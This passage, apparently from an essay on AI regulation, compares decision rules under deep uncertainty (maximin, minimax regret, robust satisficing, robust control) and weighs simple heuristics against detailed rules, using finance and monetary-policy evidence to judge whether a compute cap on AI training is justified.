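If every number in the safe column of the original table were 30 times larger, safe scaling would be worth 3,000 with no limit, 600 with the cap and 2,400 with detailed rules. A regulator using maximin would still pick the cap, because none of the worst outcomes would change and maximin gives no weight to benefits forgone in the safe scenario. The largest regrets would become 500 for no limit, 2,400 for the cap and 600 for detailed rules, so a regulator minimising the largest regret would choose no limit.

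*Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* compares maximin and minimax regret for a planner deciding whether to replace an existing policy. The planner knows how well off people are under that policy, on a scale from 0 to 1, and learns from a vote what share of them would be better off under the new one, but not how much anyone would gain or lose. Under maximin, the planner keeps the existing policy even if 99% would be better off, because the other 1% might lose enough to bring the average down. Under minimax regret, the planner adopts the new policy if the share who would gain is greater than the current average welfare. If that average is 0.6, a 70% vote is enough.

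Maximin does have the practical advantage of requiring less measurement. The regulator only has to rank the outcomes from best to worst, whereas calculating regret means putting medical advances and deaths on a common scale.

Rawls thinks maximin is most reasonable when the chooser has no reliable probabilities, cares little about the gains given up, and would find the worst outcomes of the alternatives unacceptable. Gardiner illustrates this with a choice between two gambles. One pays $100 or gets you shot, and the other pays $50 or gets you a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the odds, the extra $50 is a poor reason to risk being shot.

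Sunstein considers several objections to this defence. One is that it is trivial, because anyone would pay $1 to remove an uncertain danger of catastrophe, but real precautions cost far more. For AI, precautions would also sacrifice the large benefits that he warns against losing. Economists have also objected that maximin presupposes infinite risk aversion. Sunstein rejects this for cases of pure uncertainty, where there are no probabilities to weigh. He accepts that the objection has some force when the probability of disaster is known to fall within a narrow, low range. If that range is 0.02% to 0.05%, for example, a strict user of maximin would still pay almost anything to avoid disaster.

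He also asks what happens to a society that applies maximin to many dangers at once. Suppose it faces 20 possible catastrophes with unknown probabilities and 20 lesser but still very bad hazards, some of them 90% likely. If it spends everything on the first few catastrophes, it may have nothing left for the hazards that are very likely to happen.

Sunstein weighs how much worse the worst case is under one option than under the other against how much people lose by avoiding it. In his example, a technology could yield $2 billion a year or lose $10 million. A regulator following maximin would ban it, which would be a mistake if a loss of $10 million is tolerable. In the table, replacing no limit with the cap avoids a loss of 500 and forgoes 80 in benefits, which makes maximin fairly easy to defend. Replacing detailed rules with the cap avoids a loss of only 70 and forgoes 60, so advocates who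 compare caps only with unrestricted development are choosing the easier comparison.

Experiments on how people think society should distribute income suggest a compromise. Sunstein reports that most participants rejected both maximising the average and Rawls's focus on the worst off, and chose to maximise the average as long as nobody fell below a minimum. A regulator could similarly set a floor on losses and then choose the option with the largest gains. A floor of −100 would rule out having no limit and lead to detailed rules, while a floor of −50 would leave only the cap. Despite his objections to precaution, Sunstein considers strong protective measures reasonable when there is a real danger of catastrophe, its probability is unknown and it would be imprudent to wait and learn, even if people end up taking too many precautions.

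### Allowing part of the scaling

The regulator may be able to choose something between a complete ban and complete freedom. Manski has studied planners who can give one treatment to part of a population and another to the rest, and his result applies to a regulator who can allow a share x of the scaling developers want.

Suppose allowing all of it would bring a gain of B if scaling is safe and a harm of H if it is dangerous, and that both are proportional to x. If scaling is safe, the regulator gets Bx but could have had B, so the regret is B(1 − x). If scaling is dangerous, the best choice would have been zero, so the regret is Hx. As x increases, the first of these falls and the second rises, so the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal:

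B(1 − x) = Hx, which gives x = B / (B + H)

With B = 100 and H = 500, the regulator minimizes its largest regret by allowing one-sixth of the scaling. That regret is BH / (B + H), or about 83, compared with 100 for a complete ban and 500 for complete freedom. Maximin would still lead to a ban. Manski compares the partial choice to not putting all one's eggs in one basket, because it leaves both kinds of error possible but limits how large either can be.

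A planner can't always split an allocation in this way. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) notes that laws or norms may require treating everyone in the same position equally. The regulator must then allow all of the scaling or none of it, and minimax regret favours a ban whenever H is greater than B. *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) considers letting chance decide, which here would mean rolling a die and allowing scaling only on a six. On average, this gives the same regrets as allowing one-sixth of the scaling. But it is hard to imagine a government doing this, and if the die came up six, the whole catastrophe would still be possible.

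The more serious problem for AI is the assumption that harm is proportional. Dividing patients between two drugs does limit the damage if one drug is bad. But if one developer in six trains a model that escapes human control, the world may suffer far more than a sixth of the harm. Keeping B at 100 and H at 500, the regulator who minimises regret chooses very different shares depending on how harm rises with scaling:

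| Harm if scaling is dangerous | Share to allow | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|
| Rises in proportion to the share | 17% | 83 |
| None up to a share of 20%, then rises steadily to 500 | 31% | 69 |
| None up to a share of 20%, then the full 500 at once | 20% | 80 |
| The full 500 at once, above an unknown share that could be close to zero | 0% | 100 |

If harm builds up gradually, the regulator should accept some risk in exchange for the benefits, even past the point where harm begins. If harm sets in suddenly at a known threshold, the regulator should put a hard cap exactly there, which gives the cap in the original table. If nobody knows where the threshold is, minimax regret leads to a complete ban. An advocate who wants to use regret to support a hard cap therefore needs evidence that harm sets in suddenly, and at least a rough idea of where.

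### The case for and against "good enough"

Robust satisficing avoids some of these problems but has others. Mogensen and Thorstad's *Tough enough?* (2022) is the most careful philosophical assessment of it, and begins with why the rule is attractive. A policy that is best according to someone's favourite probabilities could be disastrous according to others that the evidence doesn't exclude. Maxmin expected utility guards against this, but it considers only the most pessimistic probabilities. If two policies do equally well at the extremes and one does much better in between, the regulator should surely prefer that one, but maxmin expected utility gives no reason to.

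A regulator using robust satisficing can consider the whole range of probabilities. Suppose an expected value of at least 10 is good enough. In the original table, the cap meets that standard up to a 50% probability of danger, detailed rules up to 47% and no limit up to 15%, so the cap is narrowly the most robust option. If the standard rises to 15, the cap meets it only up to 25%, while detailed rules meet it up to 43%.

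However, the regulator can only say that 50% is a wider range than 47% by counting each percentage point equally. Mogensen and Thorstad worry that this implicitly assigns probabilities to the values of p. If all values between 0% and 100% are equally likely, the overall probability of danger is 50%, and the regulator could have used that from the start. They suggest the reply that measuring a set of probabilities is not the same as saying how likely each is to be correct, because the evidence may not single out any of them as correct. But they note that practitioners often call probabilities "unknown", which implies that there is a correct one. The reply doesn't work at all when the regulator counts scenarios instead of probabilities, since exactly one scenario will turn out to be true.

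They also use voting theory to explain why a regulator should count the cases in which a policy is good enough rather than those in which it is best. They treat each probability as a voter. If each voter picks only its favourite policy, similar policies can split the vote. In the example, the cap is best for 54% of the range, detailed rules for 42% and no limit for 4%. If two nearly identical caps replace the single cap, and each is best for 27% of the range, detailed rules win. Under approval voting, in which each voter supports every acceptable policy, both caps would get almost all the votes the single cap would have got.

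This protection depends on using a fixed standard. Robust Decision Making analysts usually count a policy as good enough if its regret is small, which makes the result depend on the list of options again. If any regret up to 75 is acceptable, only detailed rules pass in both scenarios of the original table. If we remove "no limit" from the list, the cap passes in both as well. Mogensen and Thorstad therefore prefer a fixed standard, and they think catastrophes provide another reason for one. If an unstoppable runaway greenhouse effect were about to make the Earth uninhabitable, every policy would have zero regret, but the outcome would still be a catastrophe.

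Mogensen and Thorstad don't claim their argument is conclusive. Approval voting may be better than counting only each voter's favourite, but other voting systems need no standard of "good enough" and might be better still. The method also has no record of success, because it is too early to see the results of the long-term policies for which people recommend it.

### What a cap needs from each rule

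In the original table, the choice between the cap and detailed rules comes down to a different input under each rule.

| Rule | When the regulator should prefer the cap |
|---|---|
| Maximin | The cap's worst outcome is better than the worst outcome of detailed rules |
| Minimax regret | Detailed rules lose more than 80 if scaling is dangerous, or more than 60 if "no limit" is off the list |
| Maxmin expected utility | The highest credible probability of danger is above 46% |
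| Robust satisficing, with a fixed standard | The lowest acceptable outcome is above −70 and no higher than 0 |

Maximin supports a blunt limit most readily, but only if restraint can't cause a comparable disaster and people are willing to ignore the benefits they forgo. Advocates who don't want to defend both assumptions would do better to use regret and show that detailed rules would miss a lot of danger. If detailed rules score −200 in the dangerous scenario, minimax regret favours the cap whether or not "no limit" is an option. Maxmin expected utility then favours the cap as long as the highest credible probability of danger exceeds 23%. Evidence about how often testers and assessors would let dangerous systems through may therefore help settle the case for a cap more than further argument about decision theory.

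## Whether planning for the worst model calls for more restraint or less

Advocates of a strict AI limit might look for support in robust control, a kind of worst-case planning that economists borrowed from engineering. Economists who study central banks have worked for decades on whether it calls for stronger or weaker policy, and their answer depends on what the planner is unsure about. Doubt about a policy's effects often calls for a weaker policy, while doubt about how long a problem will persist or how fast it will grow often calls for a stronger one.

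### A planner and an imagined opponent

The planner starts with a reference model, such as a set of equations for how inflation responds to interest rates. The planner thinks this model is a good approximation but suspects it is wrong somewhere. To find a policy that copes with the errors, the planner imagines an opponent who distorts the model to do as much damage as possible. The economists Hansen and Sargent (2004), in *"Certainty Equivalence" and "Model Uncertainty"*, write this as a game:

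min over v of [ max over u of E Σ β^t ( r(y_t, u_t) + θβ v_{t+1}² ) ]

Here y_t is the state of the economy in period t, u_t is the planner's policy, r measures how well things go in that period, and β discounts later periods. The opponent's move, v, shifts the random shocks that hit the economy. It can depend on past events, so the opponent can prolong the damage as well as increase it. E is the average under the distorted model. The planner tries to raise the total and the opponent tries to lower it, but each distortion penalizes the opponent by adding θβv² to the total.

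The parameter θ sets how heavily the opponent is penalized for distorting the model. If θ is very large, the opponent leaves the model almost unchanged and the planner ends up with the ordinary best policy. As θ falls, the opponent can choose larger distortions and the planner has to prepare for them. *Robust Control and Model Misspecification* (Hansen, Sargent and colleagues, 2004) limits the distortions by their relative entropy, which measures how strongly, on average, data from the distorted model would count against the reference model. If the shocks follow a normal distribution, shifting their mean by v standard deviations gives a relative entropy of v²/2, which is why the penalty contains v².

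In *Wanting Robustness in Macroeconomics*, Hansen and Sargent propose using detection-error probabilities to choose θ, because nobody has an intuition for what it should be. An analyst simulates many datasets of the same size as the planner's, half from the reference model and half from the distorted one, and guesses which model produced each. If 50% of the guesses are wrong, the analyst cannot use the data to distinguish the models. The planner can lower θ until the error rate falls to some chosen level, such as 10%, because past data would probably have exposed any larger distortion.

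A planner with less data has to guard against bigger mistakes. A shift of a quarter of a standard deviation gives an error rate of about 11% with 100 observations, while a shift five times as large gives the same error rate with four observations.

### Doubt about what the policy does

The best-known argument for caution comes from Brainard's *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy* (1967), which predates robust control and assumes that the planner knows the probabilities.

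Suppose a problem has size 1 and x units of policy remove kx of it. The effect k averages 1, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the loss is the square of whatever remains or overshoots. The expected loss is then:

E(1 − kx)² = (1 − x)² + 0.25x²

If the effect were certain, the planner would choose x = 1 and remove the whole problem. With this much doubt, the best choice is x = 0.8, which lowers the expected loss to 0.20 from 0.25 at x = 1. The policy at x = 1 is right on average, but a stronger policy also magnifies the planner's error about k. Doubt about outside events that x does not multiply does not change the best choice. Barlevy, in *Policymaking under uncertainty* (2009), notes that Brainard was careful to argue for restraint only under certain kinds of uncertainty, though people sometimes cite his result as a general rule.

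A planner who knows only the range of possible effects can't calculate an expected loss, but can plan for the worst case, as Barlevy (2010) shows in *Robustness and Macroeconomic Policy*. If the effect is certainly positive, the planner balances the danger of doing too little against the danger of doing too much, which here gives x = 2 / (lowest effect + highest effect). With a range of 0.5 to 1.5, x is 1, so uncertainty doesn't change the policy. With a range of 0.5 to 2.5, x falls to 0.67 because the policy might be far too powerful. With a range of 0.2 to 1.2, x rises to 1.43 because the policy might be far too weak.

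If the effect could be negative, the worst-case planner does nothing, since any action could backfire. Barlevy criticises how abrupt this is. The planner chooses x = 1 when the range is 0.01 to 1.99, but x = 0 when it is −0.01 to 1.99. With either range, the worst losses from the two choices differ by only about 0.02. If the true effect is 1, however, choosing x = 1 solves the whole problem, while choosing x = 0 leaves all of it.

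### Doubt about how the problem grows

Now suppose that the planner knows exactly what the policy does but not how fast the problem will grow. A problem of size 1 will grow by a factor f between 0.5 and 1.5, and restraint has a cost of its own, so the planner minimises:

(f − x)² + x²

A planner who trusts the middle estimate, f = 1, chooses x = 0.5, while one who prepares for the worst assumes f = 1.5 and chooses x = 0.75.

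| Growth factor | Loss if x = 0.5 | Loss if x = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 1.5 | 1.25 | 1.13 |

The extra restraint reduces the loss by 0.125 in the worst case and increases it by 0.125 if the middle estimate is right. It more than doubles the loss if the problem was going to shrink anyway, which is the false-positive case for an AI limit.

The penalty version gives the same kind of answer. The opponent can choose any f but incurs a penalty of θ(f − 1)² for moving it away from 1. The planner's best choice is then x = θ / (2θ − 1). A very large θ gives 0.5, a θ of 3 gives 0.6 and a θ of 1.5 gives 0.75. If θ is below 1, the opponent's gain from a larger distortion always exceeds the penalty, so the possible loss is infinite whatever the planner does. Robust control therefore can't identify a best choice if the planner distrusts the reference model too much.

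A planner who uses probabilities would not add restraint in this example. If factors of 0.5 and 1.5 are equally likely, the average is 1 and the best choice is still 0.5. But if growth compounds for three years at the same yearly factor, the problem either shrinks to 0.125 times its original size or grows to 3.375 times. The average is then 1.75, and the best choice rises to about 0.88. With compounding, fast growth raises the average more than slow growth lowers it, which is a reason for restraint even for someone who rejects worst-case reasoning.

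Barlevy finds a similar pattern in a model where the planner doesn't know how long economic shocks last. Mistakes do more damage when shocks are persistent, because the mistakes persist too. The robust policy therefore responds more strongly to shocks than it would if the planner knew that persistence was at the middle of its range. A planner who gave symmetric probabilities to the same range would also respond more strongly, so the cause is that mistakes do more damage when persistence is high, not a special concern with the worst case.

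### What the monetary-policy studies found

Central banks often follow Brainard's advice and react to uncertainty by dampening their response or changing policy gradually, as Dupraz, Guilloux-Nefussi and Penalver (2023) observe in a paper for the Banque de France. Many early studies of robust control concluded instead that uncertainty calls for a stronger response.

Giannoni (2002) gives the clearest numbers in *Does Model Uncertainty Justify Caution?* The central bank in his model wants stable inflation and output but also dislikes large swings in interest rates. It doesn't know exactly how strongly spending responds to interest rates or inflation responds to output, so Giannoni gives each a range based on estimates from US data. Without uncertainty, the best rule raises the interest rate by 2.2 percentage points for each point of inflation. The robust rule raises it by 8.3 points, with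 the response to output held the same in both.

The stronger rule works like insurance. If the original estimates are right, it increases the central bank's loss from 2.28 to 2.46, but in the worst case it reduces the loss from 3.30 to 3.02. If these were the only two possibilities, someone minimising the average loss would choose the stronger rule only when the worst case had a probability above about 40%. Giannoni argues that his policymaker is even more cautious than Brainard's and responds more strongly because of that caution. His later paper, *Robust Optimal Policy in a Forward-Looking Model with Parameter and Shock Uncertainty*, again finds that a stronger response is likely.

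Other studies show how much the result depends on the setup. Onatski and Stock (2000), in *Robust Monetary Policy Under Model Uncertainty in a Small Model of the U.S. Economy*, find that robust policies are more aggressive in most but not all cases, and depend strongly on how the uncertainty is described. Söderström (2002), in *Monetary Policy with Uncertain Parameters*, uses probabilities and finds that, within a single model, doubt about how persistent inflation is can justify a stronger response, while doubt about the other parameters weakens it.

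Researchers disagree about whether the finding on persistence holds for a central bank that cares only about inflation, the case that *Uncertainty About the Persistence of Inflation* (2023) examines. Earlier work by Roger Craine implied that uncertainty about persistence should make such a bank respond more aggressively, whereas Söderström found that it should make no difference. Barlevy's review concludes that whether the response should be stronger or weaker depends on asymmetries in the particular problem, so planners usually have to solve each case separately.

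### Two kinds of doubt about an AI limit

An AI limit raises both kinds of doubt, about what the limit would do and about how fast the danger grows if nobody intervenes. Developers might ignore the limit, or it might push research to countries or companies that take fewer precautions. AI systems that speed up AI research could make harm compound, but the speed-up is hard to measure, as METR found at Anthropic.

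Combining the earlier problems shows how these doubts interact. Here x is the strength of the limit, k is its effect on the danger, and x² still measures the benefits people lose. The table gives the x with the best average result when growth is known and when the three-year growth is uncertain, as above.

| What the limit does | Growth known | Growth uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Works as planned | 0.50 | 0.88 |
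| 50% chance that dangerous developers ignore it | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| 25% chance that it backfires, adding as much danger as it was meant to remove | 0.25 | 0.44 |

Doubt about the limit's effect lowers the number, while doubt about compounding raises it. In the middle row the second doubt outweighs the first, so the regulator should choose a stricter limit than if the effect and the compounding were both known. In the last row the two doubts nearly cancel out. The numbers are invented, but they show that a regulator can't tell from the presence of uncertainty alone whether the limit should be stricter or looser.

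In the table, non-compliance favors a weaker limit only because restraint means giving up benefits. The calculation assumes that careful developers obey and lose those benefits even when dangerous developers carry on. If restraint sacrificed no benefits, a 50% chance that everyone ignores the limit would be no reason to weaken it, since its strength would matter only if people obeyed. Predictable evasion could even justify a stricter limit. If restraint sacrificed no benefits and the regulator knew that evasion would halve the limit's effect, the regulator should double x.

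Displacement is a stronger objection because it can reverse the limit's effect. A planner who uses probabilities would weaken the limit in proportion to that risk. Under Barlevy's worst-case rule, a planner who thinks the limit might backfire would impose no limit, however fast the danger might grow. Someone who uses robust control to justify a strict limit therefore has to show that the limit can't backfire, or assign probabilities.

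"Aggressive" also means something different in these studies than in a debate about AI limits. Giannoni's robust central bank raises interest rates sharply when inflation rises and cuts them sharply when it falls. A fixed cap on training compute doesn't change in response to new information. The closest AI equivalent of his rule would be a limit that tightens quickly when tests reveal dangerous abilities and loosens quickly when they don't. Such a limit would be more like a detailed rule than a blunt one.

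Such a limit would also depend on good measurements. Giannoni cites work by Kosuke Aoki and Athanasios Orphanides showing that a central bank should respond less when its figures for inflation and output contain errors. If tests of AI models are unreliable, a regulator who reacts strongly to every result will stop many harmless systems.

### The reference model that AI policy lacks

Robust control assumes that the planner's model is roughly right and that its errors are limited. Barlevy explains why this matters with a puzzle that the mathematician Richard Bellman posed in 1956. A hiker walks one mile straight into a forest from a road, takes a nap and forgets which direction the road is in. Walking a mile in any direction and then circling the napping spot at that distance will find the road, but could take 7.28 miles. The route with the shortest worst case never takes more than about 6.40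 miles. The hiker can work this out because they know that the road is straight and a mile away.

Economists don't have that certainty. They choose a benchmark model and a permitted distance from it, and Barlevy points out that neither choice follows from theory. But they can estimate a benchmark from decades of data, as Giannoni's ranges show, and use the same data to reject models that are too far from the benchmark. AI regulators have no agreed model and no past catastrophes from which to estimate one.

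Detection-error probabilities show how serious this gap is. Suppose the reference model puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% a year, and the only data are five years without one. An analyst trying to tell this model from one that puts the chance at 10% a year would be wrong about 30% of the time. If the planner must consider every model with a detection-error probability of at least 10%, they would have to prepare for any yearly risk up to about 28%. Evidence from tests and smaller incidents could narrow that range, but only if people agreed on how those incidents relate to catastrophe.

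Relative entropy can also make the planner overlook a danger. If the reference model gives an event zero probability, any model in which the event can happen is infinitely far from the reference model, so no finite limit on distortion will include it. A regulator whose model leaves out AI takeover will never plan for it, however low θ is. The regulator therefore has to start by listing the possible catastrophes, a step Carpenter and colleagues recommend.

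In their 2023 paper on deep uncertainty, *Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification*, Hansen and Sargent separate doubt about which of several models is right from doubt about whether each model is accurate in its details. AI regulators face both. People who see recent incidents as a crisis for alignment and those who see a cybersecurity failure are using different models, and either model could also be wrong in its details. A regulator who allows for small errors in one model is not protected if the other was the better choice.

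According to Barlevy, the economist Christopher Sims, a critic of robust control, suggests a more modest use for it. Planners can work out the robust policy and then ask what beliefs would justify it. In the growth problem, a planner minimising the average loss would choose x = 0.75 only if the expected growth factor were 1.5. An advocate of that much restraint can then be asked to defend 1.5, and a critic to say which lower number they believe.

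Regulators with several rival models and no reason to treat one as the reference could use other methods. *Economic Policy when Models Disagree* (2009) proposes a way to design policy without a reference model or probabilities for the competing scenarios, and finds that the resulting policies are robust and simple in a precise sense. A speech published by the Federal Reserve (2024) describes how some monetary researchers stopped looking for the optimal policy and instead sought simple rules that perform well across many models and conditions. To test such a rule for AI, someone would still have to write the models.

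## Testing whether a simple rule would make fewer errors

Robust control addresses how strongly a planner should act, but not how many facts a rule should use. The argument for blunt limits relies on statistics and psychology for that. Sorting AI models into dangerous and harmless ones requires a prediction about each model, and predictions based on one or two facts are sometimes more accurate than predictions based on many. The evidence for this is good, but it comes from problems where researchers could check the predictions against outcomes.

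### Bias, variance and noise

Suppose an analyst fits a rule to a sample of past cases and uses it to predict new ones. A different sample would have produced a slightly different rule. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, start from the standard formula for the average squared error of such predictions:

total error = (bias)² + variance + noise

If a rule were fitted to every possible sample of the same size, the bias would be the gap between the average of the fitted rules and the truth. The variance would be how widely the fitted rules scatter around that average. The noise is whatever no rule could predict. A method with no bias can still predict badly, because the analyst has only one sample, and the rule fitted to it may be far from the average.

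Gigerenzer and Brighton illustrate this with daily temperatures over a year. They invent a location where the true pattern is a polynomial of degree 3, take 30 noisy readings and fit polynomials of various degrees. The higher the degree, the more often the curve can bend. The degree-3 curve predicts best. Curves of degree 1 or 2 can't bend enough to follow the true pattern, so they are biased. A curve of degree 10 can take the right shape, but it also bends to follow the noise in the 30 readings, and as a result it predicts worse than the degree-2 curve.

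For real temperatures from London in 2000, again with samples of 30 observations, a degree-4 polynomial predicts best. Aikman and colleagues mistakenly present the invented example as London data. Gigerenzer and Brighton needed the invented location because separating bias from variance requires comparing the fitted curves with the true one.

### How much data a detailed rule needs

Leaving noise aside, suppose a simple rule fitted to n past cases has an error of 9 + 10/n, and a detailed rule has an error of 1 + 90/n. The first term in each is the squared bias, which more data won't reduce, and the second is the variance, which shrinks as n grows.

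| Past cases | Error of the simple rule | Error of the detailed rule |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 11 | 19 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 | 9.1 | 1.9 |

The simple rule is better with fewer than 10 cases and worse with more, but that threshold depends heavily on the simple rule's bias. If its squared bias were 2 instead of 9, the threshold would be 80 cases, and if its squared bias were 41, the threshold would be 2. Scarce data alone therefore don't show that the simple rule is better.

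The best-known real example comes from investment. The economist Harry Markowitz worked out how to divide money among assets to get the best balance of return and risk. An investor who uses his method has to estimate each asset's average return, how much that return varies and how each pair of assets moves together. Neth, Meder and colleagues (2014) calculate in *Homo heuristicus in the financial world* that this takes 65 estimates for 10 assets and 5,150 for 100. The simple alternative is to put the same amount into each asset, which requires no estimates.

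In *1/N*, DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2006) compared equal weights with 14 other models on seven sets of monthly returns, and none of them was consistently better. They measured performance partly by the Sharpe ratio, which is the return above the safe interest rate divided by its volatility. On one set, of US industry sectors, equal weights scored 0.19 a month. Markowitz's method scored 0.38 when it could use the whole record in hindsight, but 0.08 when it could use only data from before each investment.

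Small errors in the estimates cause large errors in the portfolio. In one example, two assets both return 8% a year, are equally volatile and move almost exactly together, so the best choice is to put half the money in each. If the investor mistakenly estimates the first asset's return at 9%, the method allocates 635% of the money to it and short-sells the second to pay for this.

DeMiguel and colleagues also calculated that, with 25 assets and figures typical of the US stock market, an investor would need more than 3,000 months (250 years) of data before Markowitz's basic method could be expected to beat equal weights. Investors usually use five or ten years of data.

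That figure applies when equal weights are already close to the best possible portfolio, with a Sharpe ratio of 0.12 against 0.15. If the best portfolio could reach 0.40 and equal weights only 0.20, a little over 200 months would be enough. Yuan and Zhou (2023), in *Why Naive 1/N Diversification Is Not So Naive*, reach a similar figure of 3,205 months by assuming that equal weights achieve 85% of the best possible ratio. They also explain that if one common factor drives all the returns and the remaining risks average out, an equal split approaches the best portfolio as the number of assets grows. Equal weights therefore succeed partly because they have no variance and partly because they have little bias in this market.

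Researchers still disagree about the result. *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy*, by Collins, describes a reply by Kritzman, Page and Turkington, who blame the short samples. An investor relying on the five years to February 2009 would have expected US shares to lose 5.66% a year, which no sensible person would have assumed. Kritzman and his colleagues found that optimised portfolios did better than equal weights when they used longer samples, or merely plausible guesses. However, Hsu and colleagues suggest that most claims to have beaten equal weights come from trying many methods and reporting the winners. *The Equally Weighted Portfolio Still Remains a Challenging Benchmark* (Gelmini and Uberti, 2024) repeated the original comparison with data up to 2023. No method beat equal weights on every dataset and measure, though more methods beat them on some than in the original study.

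DeMiguel and colleagues say they use equal weights only as a benchmark for more sophisticated methods, not as a recommendation. Regulators could use a one-line AI rule the same way, by asking the designers of a detailed regime to show that it predicts better than the rule.

### When heuristics work

A fast-and-frugal tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions in which at least one answer to each question leads directly to a decision. Aikman and colleagues describe one that doctors can use to decide whether a patient with a suspected heart attack needs intensive care. The doctor first checks whether the ST segment of the electrocardiogram is raised. If it is, the patient goes to intensive care. If not, the doctor asks whether chest pain is the main symptom, and if it isn't, the patient goes to an ordinary ward. For the remaining patients, the doctor checks a short list of other symptoms,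 and any one of them means intensive care. Todd and Gigerenzer (2000), in *Précis of Simple heuristics that make us smart*, note that the doctor answers at most three questions. The tree can sort patients more accurately than logistic regression, a standard statistical method that uses all the information.

Another heuristic, take-the-best, predicts which of two things scores higher on some measure. Someone comparing the populations of two cities would go through cues, such as whether a city has a major-league football team, from the most reliable to the least. They would stop at the first cue on which the cities differ and choose the city it favours. Gigerenzer and Brighton report a comparison of take-the-best with regression across 20 datasets on subjects ranging from biology to economics. Take-the-best used an average of 2.4 cues, compared with 7.7 for regression. Regression fitted the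 known cases better, but take-the-best was better at predicting new ones.

No heuristic works everywhere, so Gigerenzer and Brighton study what they call ecological rationality, the match between a heuristic and the environment in which someone uses it. Simple rules tend to do well in the following conditions:

- **There are few data.** Early research found that simply counting the cues in favour of each option worked well when there were 10 or fewer cases per cue, the cues overlapped and even the best weighting of them predicted the outcome only moderately well.
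- **The observations are noisy.** A flexible rule is then more likely to mistake accidents for patterns.
- **The cues overlap.** If two cues nearly always agree, the second adds little.
- **One cue dominates.** With weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1, the first cue outweighs all the others combined, so someone who stops there makes the same choice as someone who adds up all four.
- **The environment is unstable.** Neth and colleagues note that old market data lose their relevance when conditions change, so a long record may contain only a few useful years.

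A dominant cue does not guarantee that the take-the-best heuristic will predict best. Gigerenzer and Brighton simulated an environment in which one cue dominated and take-the-best had no bias. A more demanding version of the heuristic, which accounts for how the cues overlap, still predicted better because it had less variance.

An unstable environment can also hurt a simple rule. A fixed cap on training compute, unlike equal weights, contains a number that can go out of date, and its bias grows as training methods improve. Rapid change is therefore a reason to distrust an old cap as well as a predictor fitted to old models.

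### Is it ever best to ignore information?

Parpart, Jones and Love (2018), in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, argue that ignoring information is rarely, if ever, the best policy. They start from ridge regression, in which the analyst chooses the weights w that minimise:

‖y − Xw‖² + θ‖w‖²

Here X holds the cues for each past case and y holds the outcomes. The first term measures how badly the weighted cues fit those outcomes, and the second penalises large weights. If θ is zero, this is ordinary regression. As θ rises, the weights shrink towards zero and depend less on random variation in the sample.

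Parpart and colleagues then assume that the analyst already knows which way each cue points, for example that a football team higher in the league is more likely to win. Under that assumption, the weights also become more equal as they shrink. Only the weights' relative sizes matter when choosing between two options, so at the extreme the method simply counts the cues in favour of each. In Bayesian terms, someone who just counts cues has a prior belief about the weights so strong that no data could change it.

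Parpart and colleagues tested the whole range of methods from ordinary regression to simple counting on the 20 datasets that earlier researchers had used to show the strength of heuristics. A method in between did best on all 20, whatever the sample size. When the direction of each cue was known in advance, even ordinary regression beat simple counting. They conclude that heuristics do well because their built-in assumptions are roughly right, and that the analyst can do better by holding the same assumptions less rigidly.

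A defender of heuristics can reply that the best value of θ depends on the environment. Analysts usually find it by testing which of several values best predicts cases they have set aside. Without such cases, they have to guess, and someone who sets θ too low could do worse than someone who simply counts. This reply has some force for AI catastrophes, but it supports simple rules only as a fallback, which is a weaker claim than saying that less information is better. A regulator who accepts Parpart and colleagues' result might start with a compute threshold and let test results move it up or down by a limited amount.

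Another objection is that the largest neural networks have enormous numbers of adjustable parameters, yet they predict new cases well. In many experiments, error on new cases rises as a network approaches the size at which it can fit its training data perfectly, then falls again as the network grows further. Researchers call this double descent. A common explanation is that training tends to find smooth solutions among the many that fit, so the network behaves as if it were simpler than its size suggests.

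The formula for error still holds in these cases, but the number of parameters is a poor guide to variance. A critic therefore can't show that a detailed AI rule will overfit (mistake accidents of the sample for real patterns) just by counting its criteria. Gigerenzer and Brighton report that take-the-best beat a neural network at comparing city populations, but that network had only three layers, so the result is little evidence about today's systems. But large networks usually learn from huge numbers of examples, so their success is no reason to think that one could predict AI catastrophes without any examples.

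### Heuristics for institutions

Most research on heuristics concerns individuals, but legislatures and agencies make the rules for AI. In *General-purpose institutional decisionmaking heuristics*, the philosopher David Thorstad doubts that rules suited to individuals will often suit institutions. People use shortcuts partly because their time and attention are limited, but an institution can hire experts and collect more evidence. Evolution has shaped some of the shortcuts people use, while institutions can learn only from their own experience. The members of an institution may also struggle to agree on what counts as good enough. Finally, institutions often face higher stakes, and taking the first acceptable option makes sense for a small purchase like an apple but not for a large one like an orchard.

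Thorstad acknowledges that heuristics can be useful even when time and attention aren't limited. Equal weights can beat optimisation even for an investor with unlimited computing power, because more computation can't make up for missing data. His point about evidence is more of a problem for blunt limits, because an AI regulator can pay for more tests, whereas an investor can't create another 200 years of stock prices. If those tests predict the danger, the regulator can reduce the uncertainty that made the simple rule attractive.

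Companies use simple rules. Thorstad mentions Cisco's rule that any company it acquires must have no more than 75 employees, of whom at least 75% are engineers. Like a compute cap, this rule sets limits using numbers that are easy to check. But such rules are specific to a firm or industry, and companies develop them through experience. Cisco can see how its acquisitions turn out and revise the rule, while a regulator trying to prevent the first AI catastrophe has no comparable record.

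Thorstad recommends that institutions facing deep uncertainty treat the methods designed for it as heuristics in their own right. His example is the Thames Estuary 2100 project, whose planners had to strengthen London's flood defences for a century without reliable forecasts of local sea levels. Parts of the city could flood if they built too low, but building too high would waste billions of pounds. They used ideas from these methods alongside conventional analysis. Advocates of a one-number cap can therefore cite Thorstad in support of heuristics for governments, but his heuristics are ways of comparing policies and provide little support for the cap itself.

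### Applying the test to AI

Predicting AI catastrophes seems to meet several of the conditions that favour a simple rule. There are no past cases, test results are noisy and training methods change quickly, which suggests that a detailed predictor would have high variance. It doesn't show that a blunt limit would have low bias. In the earlier formula, the simple rule's squared bias could be 2 or 900, and nobody can find out which by comparing its predictions with actual catastrophes. Investors, by contrast, see their returns every month, and bank regulators can study banks that failed. Someone who says that a compute cap would make fewer errors about catastrophe than expert assessors is relying on a judgement about the cap's bias, and should give reasons for it.

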